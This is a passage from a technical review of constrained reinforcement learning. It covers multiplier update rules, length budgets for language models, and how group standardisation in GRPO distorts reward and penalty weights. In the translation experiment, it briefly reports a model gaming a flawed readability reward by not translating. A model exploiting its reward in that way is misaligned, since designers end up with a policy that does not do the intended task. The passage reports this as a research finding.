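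Results from *CSPO*, which used the same software library and a cost limit of 25, suggest that the gains matter a lot. On its version of PointGoal, PID control reached a return of only 6.4 at a cost of 25.1, compared with 24.7 at a cost of 30.8 in the larger study. The standard update gave similar results in both, with returns of 21.8 and 22.8 and costs of 22.0 and 25.5. PID gains copied from another project may therefore work poorly.

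Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several limits, including at least one on a steep part of the trade-off curve and one on a flatter part. For PointCircle, they suggest limits of 20 and 150.

### Faster responses to the current cost

Four methods from 2026 are designed to correct violations sooner by making the effective weight depend directly on the current cost, as a proportional controller does. They differ in how they set the strength of that response.

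*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything that moves the cost unpredictably, including policy changes and measurement noise, as one disturbance. It estimates the disturbance from recent costs and sets λ to cancel it. The method also replaces the fixed limit d with a target r(t) that starts at the initial cost and falls smoothly to d, so an untrained policy that is far over the limit does not trigger a huge increase in λ.

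With e for the difference between the current cost and the target, the rule works out as

λ = (k_p + ωk_d) × e + (k_d + ω) × (rate of change of e) + ωk_p × (accumulated e) − r″

where k_p and k_d are gains, ω controls how quickly the disturbance estimate adapts, and r″ is the second derivative of the target. If the target is constant, r″ is zero and this is an ordinary PID controller. The practical differences are the moving target and a procedure that estimates a safe minimum for ω from the measured costs.

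Zhang and colleagues removed each part in turn and found that both helped. The table gives results for PPO on RacecarGoal, a navigation task with a simulated racing car.

| Method | Share of training in violation | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multiplier update | 84% | 53.4 |
| PID control | 79% | 46.4 |
| ADRC without the moving target | 65% | 36.4 |
| ADRC without adjusting ω | 54% | 34.7 |
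| Full ADRC | 33% | 21.2 |

Across two tasks and four learning algorithms, ADRC always gave the lowest share of training in violation, but that share still ranged from 29% to 71%. It barely helped on RacecarGoal with DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that learn from stored past experience. TD3, for example, was in violation for 73% of training with PID control and 71% with ADRC.

Zhang and colleagues present the bound on ω as a way to avoid trial and error, but the other gains still matter. On RacecarGoal, lowering k_p from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01 cut the share of violations from 70% to 33% and then to 20%. All three settings beat the PID baseline, whose gains may not have suited the task either.

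Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different problem. Suppose the policy stays fixed, and a program looks for the λ between 0 and some maximum that minimises λ(d − J_C). The answer is zero if the cost is below the limit and the maximum if it is above, however small the difference. The usual update avoids this on-off response by taking small steps, at the price of reacting late. Their method, SDLA, adds two terms to the expression so that its exact minimum changes smoothly with the cost. When λ is between its bounds, it satisfies

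λ = β × (average cost + weighted cost − d)

The weighted cost is an average that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return, and β sets how strongly the weights depend on that return. The weights have the same exponential form as in the entropic objective, but β here is not that objective's risk setting. A simple numerical search finds λ for each batch, so the method has no multiplier step size.

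If all episodes have the same cost c, the formula becomes λ = β(2c − d), so the penalty starts when the cost reaches half the limit. With the paper's default of β = 0.1 and a limit of 25, λ is 0 at a cost of 12.5 and 2.5 at the limit. Like any proportional controller, this rule settles exactly at the limit only if β matches the task. If a task needs λ = 5, the cost would settle at 37.5. Yu and colleagues prove that the right β is the optimal multiplier divided by the weighted cost at the solution, a ratio the designer would have to know in advance.

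In the delivery example with d = 0.1, that value is 5/0.1 = 50. With β = 0.1, λ could never exceed 0.19, and the robot would keep driving recklessly. The scale of the costs and rewards therefore matters as much as it does for a fixed weight.

SDLA nevertheless worked well on the benchmarks. With a limit of 25, the standard update violated the constraint for 38.7% of training on Ant and 41.7% on Walker2d, compared with 6.7% and 13.0% for SDLA. SDLA's final return on Ant was about the same (3,200 against 3,206). The improvement came from moving λ at the right time, not from keeping it steadier, since SDLA moved λ more than ten times as far per update on average.

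A simpler version started the penalty at half the limit but did not adapt its centre to the average cost. It violated the constraint for 24.8% of training on Ant, so acting early explains only part of the benefit. Every value of β from 0.1 upwards kept the average final cost below 25, so the choice of β mattered less than the theory might suggest.

Yu and colleagues also tested SDLA on HASARD, a set of six tasks in which an agent sees a three-dimensional world through a camera. Each task has three difficulty levels. Only SDLA kept its average cost within the limit in all 18 settings, and in six of them it earned a higher average reward than human players. The baseline results came from archived runs, and each human average covers only ten episodes.

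*CSPO* keeps the standard multiplier and adds its gradient-scaled quadratic penalty, which acts only during violations. The effective weight is

λ + α × max(0, excess) / (length of the cost gradient)²

The extra term is zero for policies that satisfy the constraint, so it does not move the solution away from the limit. A penalty that starts before the limit is reached can do so. The experiments set α, the fraction of the excess to remove, to 0.85 for walking and running robots, whose violations tend to be sudden, and to 0.3 for navigation.

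On all four navigation tasks, *CSPO* reports the highest return among the methods that met the limit. On HalfCheetah, however, CSPO's return was 2,008, while FOCOPS reached 2,871 and also stayed within the limit. APPO, an earlier method with a similar quadratic term but no gradient scaling, had a lower return than CSPO on all nine tasks, though the difference on PointGoal was small (23.1 against 23.8). The scaling probably helps, but APPO differs from CSPO in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaling.

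### A multiplier for each state

A single λ gives the penalty the same weight everywhere. If a requirement must hold in every state, a weight large enough to keep a robot away from obstacles may make it needlessly cautious in open space. One solution is to train a neural network that outputs a separate λ(x) for each state x.

This makes oscillation worse. When the network raises λ near an obstacle, it tends to raise it in neighbouring safe states too, and later updates can erase penalties that are still needed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, make two changes. They add a quadratic penalty, which responds immediately while the multipliers catch up. They also compute a target for each state,

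target = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

and train the network to predict it. Here F(x) measures expected future violations from state x, and ρ is the weight of the quadratic penalty. Earlier methods instead changed the network's parameters in proportion to the violation, which does not change λ(x) by the intended amount in each state.

Their violation measure, F(x), is never negative, so with a limit of zero the target could never be lower than the current multiplier, and penalties would only accumulate. In the experiments, they set the limit to 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. This also lets multipliers fall again in safe states.

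The method had the best overall balance of return and cost, averaged over eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. The earlier multiplier network oscillated strongly, while PID control was steadier but often had lower returns. Replacing the prediction target with the usual gradient update brought back some of the oscillation, so the quadratic penalty alone was not enough to prevent it.

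In maps of the trained multipliers, the area of high λ around an obstacle grew with the robot's speed, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes that return is a concave function of the policy, that violations are a convex function of it, and that the networks represent their targets exactly. Neural-network policies do not generally satisfy these conditions.

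None of these four papers compares its method with the other three. For a single average limit, the standard update is still a sensible baseline, given its results in the larger comparison. A designer who sees regular cycles can then add a proportional term, and should tune its gain on the task.

### Adaptive penalties for language models

Language-model developers began using adaptive multipliers when training on human preferences in 2023. *Safe RLHF*, by Dai and colleagues, trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then trained the language model to be helpful, with a multiplier on the harm penalty that rose when the average harm score exceeded a limit. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, by Moskovitz and colleagues, combined several reward models and used multipliers to keep each score from rising past the point where higher scores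 no longer meant better answers.

A limit on answer length is easier to measure. *LACONIC* adds one to GRPO by setting a budget B for the average number of tokens. The multiplier update uses the relative excess of the average length L̄:

λ ← λ + η × (L̄/B − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling

The reward for one answer is its task reward minus λ × max(0, L/B − 1), where L is its length and B is the budget, so an answer within the budget gains nothing from being shorter. In an experiment with a budget of 1,500, a penalty without this cut-off made answers collapse to very short, useless text early in training, and accuracy fell sharply. Group standardisation may contribute to this collapse. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels λ.

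The cut-off changes the problem slightly. The budget applies to the average length, so a long answer to a hard question should be acceptable if other answers are short. But whenever λ is above zero, every answer over the budget incurs a penalty. *LACONIC* proves that the loss in expected reward is at most the budget B divided by the maximum length. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, this bound allows accuracy to fall by 50 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

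If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a large enough λ would make a short wrong answer score higher than a long correct one. To prevent this, *LACONIC* suggests a ceiling on λ of B/(maximum length − B). With B = 1,500 and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is 0.6, and at that value the longest correct answer earns exactly 0. However, if meeting the length limit requires a λ above the ceiling, the limit can't be met.

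The main experiment trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model for mathematical reasoning, for 300 steps. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks. ThinkPrune shortens answers by lowering a length cap in stages, and Efficient-Reasoning uses a length penalty with a fixed coefficient.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a length penalty | 48.4% | 3,484 |
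| Efficient-Reasoning | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| *LACONIC*, B = 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

*LACONIC* cut answer length by 52% and lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. Its answers were shorter and more accurate than those trained with the fixed penalty, although the table includes only one version of that penalty. Shorter answers made each training step 19% faster than with GRPO and reduced memory use by 22%. On a second model, which started with answers of 9,940 tokens, *LACONIC* cut the length by 71%, and accuracy fell from 46.7% to 44.6%. GRPO alone reached almost the same accuracy, 44.5%, with answers of 4,892 tokens.

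The budget held during training but not on the tests. Training drove the average length below the budget and then kept it close, and multiplier step sizes of 0.002 and 0.01 gave similar results. On the benchmarks, answers were longer than the budget for every value tried:

| Budget in training | Tokens per answer on the tests | Excess | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 23% | 50.3% |
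| 1,750 | 2,410 | 38% | 49.1% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 41% | 48.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 64% | 47.1% |

Part of the difference comes from the difficulty of the questions. With a budget of 2,000, the model used 3,976 tokens on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but only 1,556 on the easier MATH benchmark. The tests also allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, while training stopped them at 4,000. A multiplier controls the average only for the questions and settings used in training, so a designer with a firm budget has to train on questions like those the model will get in use, or set a lower budget in training.

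## Keeping reward and penalty on comparable scales

The rules for adjusting λ assume that doubling it doubles the cost's influence on the policy. This is often untrue in training code, because the length of the gradient, the critic's targets and the standardisation of rewards can all depend on λ. The cost's effective weight may therefore differ from the one the designer set or the multiplier update computed.

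### Rescaling the gradient

A Lagrangian method moves the policy along ∇J_R − λ∇J_C. If the two gradients each have length 1 and are at right angles, this sum has length 1.4 at λ = 1 and 50 at λ = 50, so with a fixed learning rate, a large λ produces steps big enough to destabilise training. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, cancel the effect of a slow rise in λ but not of a sudden jump.

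Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who introduced PID control of the multiplier, divide the whole gradient by 1 + λ:

(∇J_R − λ∇J_C) / (1 + λ) = (1 − u)∇J_R − u∇J_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ)

The weights 1 − u and u add up to 1, so the combined gradient is never longer than the longer of the two gradients. The division doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ, but it slows learning about the reward when λ is large. At λ = 50, for example, the reward gradient has a weight of only 0.02.

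In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) extend this to several limits. They pass the multipliers through a softmax, which makes them positive and keeps their sum below 1, and give the reward the remaining weight. To test this, they imposed an impossible limit, that an agent must never touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, the multiplier kept growing, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. With the softmax, the multiplier and the critic's error stayed bounded.

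When there are many limits, the softmax can give them nearly all the weight, leaving little for the main reward. With five limits, the agent met every limit but failed at its navigation task. Roy and colleagues added a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and let its multiplier also raise the weight of the main reward. The agent then met the limits and solved the task.

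Dividing by 1 + λ does not remove the effect of units. If every reward becomes ten times as large, the correct λ does too, and the designer has to multiply the starting value and the controller gains by ten to get the same training run. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the cost gradient by

β = length of ∇J_R / length of ∇J_C

At a solution where the limit is active, ∇J_R equals λ* times ∇J_C, so β equals λ*. The multiplier then settles at 1 whatever the units. In tests on the navigation task PointGoal with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, the three runs differed dramatically without β but were nearly identical with it.

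Both lengths are noisy estimates, so Stooke and colleagues average β over recent updates. *CSPO*, which divides its quadratic penalty by the squared length of the cost gradient, smooths and clips this scaling factor for stability.

### One critic or two

A single critic trained on the penalised reward must predict V_R − λV_C, where V_R is the expected future reward and V_C is the expected future cost. Suppose V_R is 50 and V_C is 10 in some state. Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the correct prediction from 40 to 30, although the policy has not changed. Until the critic learns the new value, its prediction is about 10 too high, and the estimated advantages of all actions in that state can be too low.

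Training one critic to predict reward and another to predict cost avoids the problem. The algorithm combines their advantages as A_R − λA_C, so a new λ takes effect immediately, and the critics' targets change only when the policy does. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for this reason, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same reason for training one critic per limit plus one for the reward. Tessler and colleagues made a single critic work, but their multiplier changed very slowly. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two critics are now the usual choice in constrained actor-critic methods. They can share most of their parameters, so the extra computation may be small.

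In algorithms such as soft actor-critic, the policy follows the critics' predictions directly, so it moves towards any action for which the cost critic wrongly predicts a very low cost. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which the predicted cost fell to about −800, although true values had to be between 0 and 100, and the return collapsed. The remedy was to keep the critic's predictions from going below zero, since costs are never negative.

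### What group standardisation does to the weights

GRPO has no critic, but dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the weights in another way. The obvious method is to standardise each answer's penalised reward within its group. The penalised reward is S = R − Σ λ_k C_k, where R is the answer's reward, C_k is its cost under limit k, and λ_k is the weight on that cost.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* works out which weights this method applies. Let Z_R be the standardised reward, (R − mean)/σ_R, and Z_k the standardised cost, (C_k − mean)/σ_k. The deviation of R from its mean is then σ_R Z_R, and the deviation of C_k is σ_k Z_k. Substituting these into the standardised S gives

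A = (σ_R/σ_total) Z_R − Σ_k (λ_k σ_k/σ_total) Z_k

where σ_total is the standard deviation of S. The weight on each standardised cost is therefore λ_k × σ_k/σ_total instead of λ_k. A cost that varies a lot within the group gets more weight than one that varies little. Since σ_total depends on every λ, changing one multiplier also changes the weight on the reward and on all the other costs.

The paper's alternative is to standardise the reward and each cost separately and then combine them:

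A = Z_R − Σ_k λ_k Z_k

Each λ_k is now exactly the weight on its standardised cost. In the paper's version, a softmax also sets the weight on Z_R, so raising one multiplier still lowers the other weights, but the standard deviations no longer add to this effect.

The paper says the first method distorts the balance between the components, which is true of the standardised components. But within one group, dividing by σ_total scales all the advantages equally, so a violation still offsets exactly λ units of reward, as in the original Lagrangian. The distortion appears when the optimiser adds up groups with different σ_total.

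### A group of eight answers

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question. Four are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other four earn 0. One of the correct answers breaks a limit and incurs a cost of 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the reward and 0.33 for the cost. The table shows the weights on the standardised reward and cost, followed by the advantages.

| Method | Reward weight | Cost weight | Correct, within the limit (3) | Correct, over the limit (1) | Wrong, within the limit (4) |
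|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined first, λ = 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.13 | −0.94 |
| Separate, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.19 | −0.32 | −0.81 |
| Combined first, λ = 1 | 1.03 | 0.68 | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Separate, λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.38 | −1.65 | −0.62 |
| Combined first, λ = 4 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 0.82 | −2.45 | 0 |
| Separate, λ = 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.51 | −9.58 | 0.51 |

At λ = 0.5, combining reward and cost before standardising raises the violating answer's probability, because its penalised reward of 0.5 is slightly above the group's average of 0.44. Standardising them separately lowers that probability, because the cost varies less than the reward, so dividing each by its own standard deviation gives the cost more relative weight.

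If the designer combines reward and cost before standardising, raising λ from 1 to 4 increases the cost weight by only 58% and cuts the reward weight by more than half. If the designer standardises them separately, the cost weight and the cost's contribution to the advantages both rise fourfold. This brings back oversized steps, so these methods need another way to limit the combined advantages, such as a softmax or a second standardisation over the whole batch.

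The violator's standardised cost is 2.65. In a group of G answers with a single violator, the mean cost is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the standardised cost is

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

When costs are standardized within a group of 16 answers, a lone violator gets a standardized cost of 3.87. This value doesn't depend on the size of the violation, because a larger cost increases the standard deviation in the same proportion. If the cost measures severity, a lone answer that barely breaks the limit gets the same penalty as one that breaks it badly.

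If no answer in a group violates the limit, all the costs are equal and neither method provides a cost signal. When 1% of answers violate the limit, 92% of groups of eight contain no violation. The average cost over the batch still determines the multiplier update, but the policy learns about the limit only from the remaining 8% of groups.

### Evidence from a gridworld and GSM8K

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* first compares the two methods on a 10 × 10 grid, where a fifth of the squares are lava and an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The agent's battery loses 5% of its charge at every step, and the agent must stand still to recharge. Entering lava and letting the charge fall below 10% are costs, each with a limit of 1%.

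Over five seeds, training was more stable when rewards and costs were standardised separately. Both costs rose towards their limits, so the agent used the violations it was allowed. When rewards and costs were combined before standardisation, both costs fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. Combining them first also led to worse final performance in two variants, one without a battery limit and one with a looser battery limit.

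The same problem appeared in a test with fixed weights. When the penalty was combined with the reward before standardisation, a lava weight of only 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum. With separate standardisation, lava visits fell gradually as the weight increased, and the agent reached the goal more often.

Ties in the reward probably explain much of this. If every episode in a group reaches the goal, or none does, only the costs vary. If there is only one cost, standardising the combined signal then cancels λ, as can happen with a length penalty when every answer is correct. Such groups are common early in training when the reward is rare, and they push the policy to avoid the cost at full strength, even at λ = 0.01. Standardising the reward and cost separately keeps the cost's weight at λ in these groups.

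The second test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The models had to answer as briefly as possible, subject to limits on how often an answer could be wrong, misformatted or non-integer. The table gives the share of correct answers on the test questions, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Training | 1.5B parameters | 3B parameters | 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, combined first | 0.640 (247) | 0.751 (335) | 0.731 (120) |
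| Lagrangian, separate | 0.712 (293) | 0.802 (350) | 0.887 (257) |
| Fixed weights, separate (GDPO) | 0.629 (297) | 0.770 (330) | 0.768 (127) |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 0.604 (347) | 0.642 (753) | 0.891 (328) |

Standardising reward and penalty separately gave more correct answers than combining them first at every model size. It also scored higher on the driving benchmark. At 7B, combining first produced very short answers and lost 16 percentage points of correctness. GDPO, which also standardises separately but doesn't adapt its weights, did only slightly better than combining first. A high score at this size therefore required both separate standardisation and adaptive multipliers. PPO with a Lagrangian did as well as that combination at 7B but needed a critic and did much worse at the smaller sizes.

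The 7B model trained by combining first met its 95% threshold on the training questions, so part of its shortfall on the test may come from poor generalisation.

### Rewards with unequal variance

The same problem arises without constraints, when a designer adds several rewards together. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between the GRPO advantage and reward i is σ_i/σ_total, where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i and σ_total is that of the sum. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second. If the designer standardises K uncorrelated rewards separately before adding them, every correlation is 1/√K, or 0.71 for two rewards.

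One experiment tested this on a choice among 50 actions with three rewards, which all depended on the same underlying quality of the action but had noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO failed to improve the two less noisy rewards or did so slowly, whereas separate standardisation improved all three. This example favours separate standardisation because the most variable reward is also the least informative. If a reward varies because the answers really differ, dividing by its standard deviation discards useful information.

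In a more realistic test, language models were trained to translate English, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to raise its readability score by not translating. When it was asked to translate into Chinese, the share of its outputs not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after. The share after training was 70.7% when GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, and 5.6% when each reward was standardised separately.

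The designer could also have fixed the reward. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, the share of such text fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with their method. A language model preferred the GRPO translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, and preferred those from their method 74.0% of the time. Most of the earlier difference between the two methods therefore came from a flaw in the readability score, which training with GRPO favored because that score varied more.

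Giving two rewards equal influence can also prevent learning. In another experiment, one reward favoured long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. When each reward was standardised separately, both scores stayed near their starting values, because improvements in one tended to cancel losses in the other. Ichihara and colleagues count this as a success, but a designer who cares more about one reward would have to give it more weight. They name safety and style as an example of objectives that should not count equally, but leave the choice of weights to future work.

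### GDPO and the difficulty of each reward

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward separately before adding them, because standardising the sum removes information. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and a group of two answers, the first of which fails both tests. Standardising the sum gives advantages of −1 and +1 whether the second answer passes one test or both. Separate standardisation gives −2 and +2 when it passes both. GDPO then standardises the results again over the whole batch, so the size of the update does not grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

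In another example that doesn't work, Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages when three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Each answer's rewards sum to 1, so GRPO learns nothing. GDPO's advantages for each reward are non-zero, but one set is exactly the negative of the other, so they cancel when added with equal weights.

The method was tested by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The results are averages over five runs.

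| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Leaving out the division helped Rawal and colleagues in their driving experiment, but here it stopped the model from learning the format at all. One likely reason is that the format reward has a smaller range than the correctness reward. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, ordinary GRPO scales up their differences in format reward to a size comparable to the correctness differences in other groups. Without the division, the format differences stay small by comparison.

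In a second experiment, models trained on mathematics earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with GRPO scored 50.2% and exceeded the length limit in 2.1% of answers. With GDPO, it scored 53.1% and exceeded the limit in 0.2%. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% but exceeded the limit in 85.6% of answers. GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO on some other benchmarks.

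One reward can be easier to earn than another even when both are on the same scale. In training runs with a smaller model, both GDPO and GRPO reached the maximum length reward within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Reducing the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this rule, GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME and exceeded the limit in 12.3% of answers, while GRPO scored 53.3% and exceeded it in 29.2%.

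### Faithful GRPO

*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) combines separate standardisation with adaptive multipliers to improve the reasoning of a model that answers questions about images. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of answers whose written reasoning contradicted the conclusion rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. The method therefore sets minimum levels for consistency and for two measures of how well the reasoning matches the image. The consistency score counts only on correct answers, because otherwise the model could raise it with answers that are consistent but wrong.

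| Training | Accuracy | Contradictory reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Quality scores added before standardising | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Quality scores multiplied in before standardising | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate standardisation, all multipliers fixed at 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Separate standardisation, adaptive multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Kancheti and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to separate standardisation, because fixed multipliers already achieved most of it. But adding the quality scores to the reward had removed most of the contradictions on its own. The versions that combined the scores first also used different weights and left out one of the two image measures, so the table does not isolate the effect of standardisation. Accuracy differs by only one or two percentage points.

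Standardising each score separately prevents a score with little variation from being outweighed by one with a lot. Kancheti and colleagues also argue that it prevents a quality score from disappearing when all answers in a group have the same value, but a constant score becomes zero even when standardised on its own.

### The price of separate standardisation

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* acknowledges that separate standardisation does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. For one cost, the advantage can be written as

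A = (1/σ_R) × [ (R − mean) − λ(σ_R/σ_C)(C − mean) ]

A violation therefore offsets λσ_R/σ_C units of reward instead of λ, and this amount differs between prompts. It is 1.51λ in the group of eight above and 0.66λ in a group with one correct answer and four violations. The Lagrangian would use λ for both prompts, so that the policy's allowed violations occur where they add the most reward.

The multiplier update still uses the measured average cost, so λ keeps rising while the policy is over the limit. The policy can therefore meet the limit but earn less return than the best feasible policy. The final λ also no longer measures how much return the designer would gain by relaxing the limit.

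Fixed scales avoid this distortion. The designer can divide the reward and each cost by a constant, such as its standard deviation under the initial policy, and then subtract the mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. This only changes the units, so the Lagrangian keeps the same solutions. Ichihara and colleagues tried fixed means and standard deviations in their translation task. The model did not exploit the readability score, and the results were only slightly worse than when they standardised separately within each group. However, they warn that these statistics differ between types of text, which can make training unstable. The designer should therefore measure them on the kind of data the model will train on.

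## Recognising failure in training and checking that the limit is met

The penalised return can rise without the policy improving. If the cost is 20 and a multiplier update lowers λ from 5 to 4, the penalised return rises by 20 even though the policy behaves the same. The designer therefore has to log the parts of the reward separately during training, and then test the finished policy against the limit on new episodes.

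### What to log

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Return | The raw score, before any curve or penalty |
| Each cost | The undiscounted total per episode, and the average per step |
| λ | One value per limit, with the time spent at any ceiling |
| Cost's share of the gradient | Length of λ∇J_C, divided by the sum of the lengths of ∇J_R and λ∇J_C |
| Effective sample share | (Σw)² / (N × Σw²) for N samples with weights w |
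| Episode length | The average, with the reason each episode ended |
| Refusal or inactivity rate | The share of answers that decline the task, or of episodes in which the robot barely moves |

The gradient share is 0.5 at a solution where the limit is active, because ∇J_R and λ∇J_C are equal there and cancel. A share near 0 means the penalty hardly affects the policy, and a share near 1 means the reward hardly does. Sampling noise lengthens both gradients, so it is better to average each one over several batches before measuring its length. This takes extra computation, but a reading every 50 updates or so is enough.

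The inactivity rate matters because a robot that stands still, or a language model that refuses every request, can meet most limits.

Logged costs can also be out of date. Training with fast simulators often means running thousands of copies of a task at once and updating the policy after a few steps of each. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the policy changes every 20, a finished episode was produced by 50 successive policies. Its total cost lags behind the current policy, and this kind of delay makes multipliers oscillate. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, start groups of copies at different points in the episode, so that every batch covers every stage, and add up the average costs of the stages. All the actions then come from the current policy, but earlier policies still influence the states in which each stage begins, so Lim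 and Yoo train a separate network to estimate a correction.

### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost cycles around the limit | Multiplier overshoot, out-of-date costs or noise | Fix λ at its average over a cycle. If the swings stop, the multiplier loop caused them. If they continue, try larger batches. |
| Cost stays at zero and return is low | A penalty that is too strong, or a task the policy has not learned | Continue a copy of the run without the penalty. If the return rises, the penalty was holding it back. |
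| Episodes get shorter | Early exit to escape penalties, more failures, or faster success | Sort the episodes by how they ended, and check whether the cost per step has fallen too. |
| One sample dominates the updates | β too large for the spread of returns, or a scoring error | Score that sample several more times. If the score repeats, lower β. If it doesn't, fix the scoring. |
| λ stays at its ceiling and cost stays high | An unreachable limit, a ceiling that is too low, or a missing cost signal | Check the gradient share, then train a copy on the cost alone. |

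With the standard update, λ peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, which helps to distinguish multiplier cycles from random noise, since noise produces no such regular lag. If holding λ constant stops the swings, the designer can recompute the cost from the current policy's episodes to find out whether a delay in the cost estimate contributed.

When the cost is stuck at zero, the designer can tell from λ whether waiting will help. Each standard update at zero cost lowers λ by the step size times the limit, so with a step size of 0.001 and a limit of 10, λ needs 500 updates to fall from 5 to 0. If λ is already near zero, waiting will not help, and the designer should check the inactivity rate and the reward standardisation, which can apply a penalty at full strength even when λ is tiny.

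Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no solution can satisfy the constraint. A ceiling on λ hides this growth, so the log should include how long λ stays at the ceiling. To avoid setting an impossible limit, the designer can first train an agent without a penalty and measure its cost. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) set its limits at half the cost of such an agent, so that safety mattered but the task remained possible.

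### A worked diagnosis

The following logs are invented. A simulated warehouse robot has a limit of 10 on its average cost per episode, and every episode lasts 500 steps. Training starts from a policy trained without a penalty and uses the standard update for the multiplier λ, with a step size of 0.001 and a ceiling of 5 on λ.

| Update | Return | Cost | λ | Cost's share of the gradient | Inactive episodes |
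|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40.0 | 0 | – | 1% |
| 100 | 188 | 30.1 | 2.47 | 0.51 | 1% |
| 200 | 166 | 23.5 | 4.13 | 0.51 | 2% |
| 300 | 150 | 20.0 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 600 | 150 | 20.0 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2% |

The cost has levelled off at twice the limit. More training at these settings is unlikely to help, because neither the return nor the cost has changed for 300 updates. A gradient share of 0.50 means that the cost signal is present and the penalty pushes the policy as hard as the reward does, so the policy has settled at the best trade-off for λ = 5. Either the ceiling on λ is too low or the limit can't be met.

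To find out which, the designer copies the policy from update 600 and trains the copy on the cost alone. Its cost falls to 2 within 200 updates, so the limit is reachable. However, the copy is inactive in 90% of episodes, so this test does not show how much return a policy can keep at a cost of 10.

The designer can roughly estimate the required λ from the log. Between updates 200 and 300, λ rose by 0.87 and the cost fell by 3.5, or about 4 per unit of λ. Lowering the cost by another 10 should therefore require a λ of about 7.5. The designer raises the ceiling on λ to 10 and resumes the original run. After 1,000 more updates, λ is 7.45, the cost is 10.2 and still falling slowly, and the return is 89.

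The ceiling was the problem, but whoever set the limit may want to know that removing the last 10 units of cost lowered return from 150 to about 90. If the copy's cost had stalled at 15, raising the ceiling would probably not have helped, and the designer would have had to change the limit, the task or the policy network.

### What an average can hide

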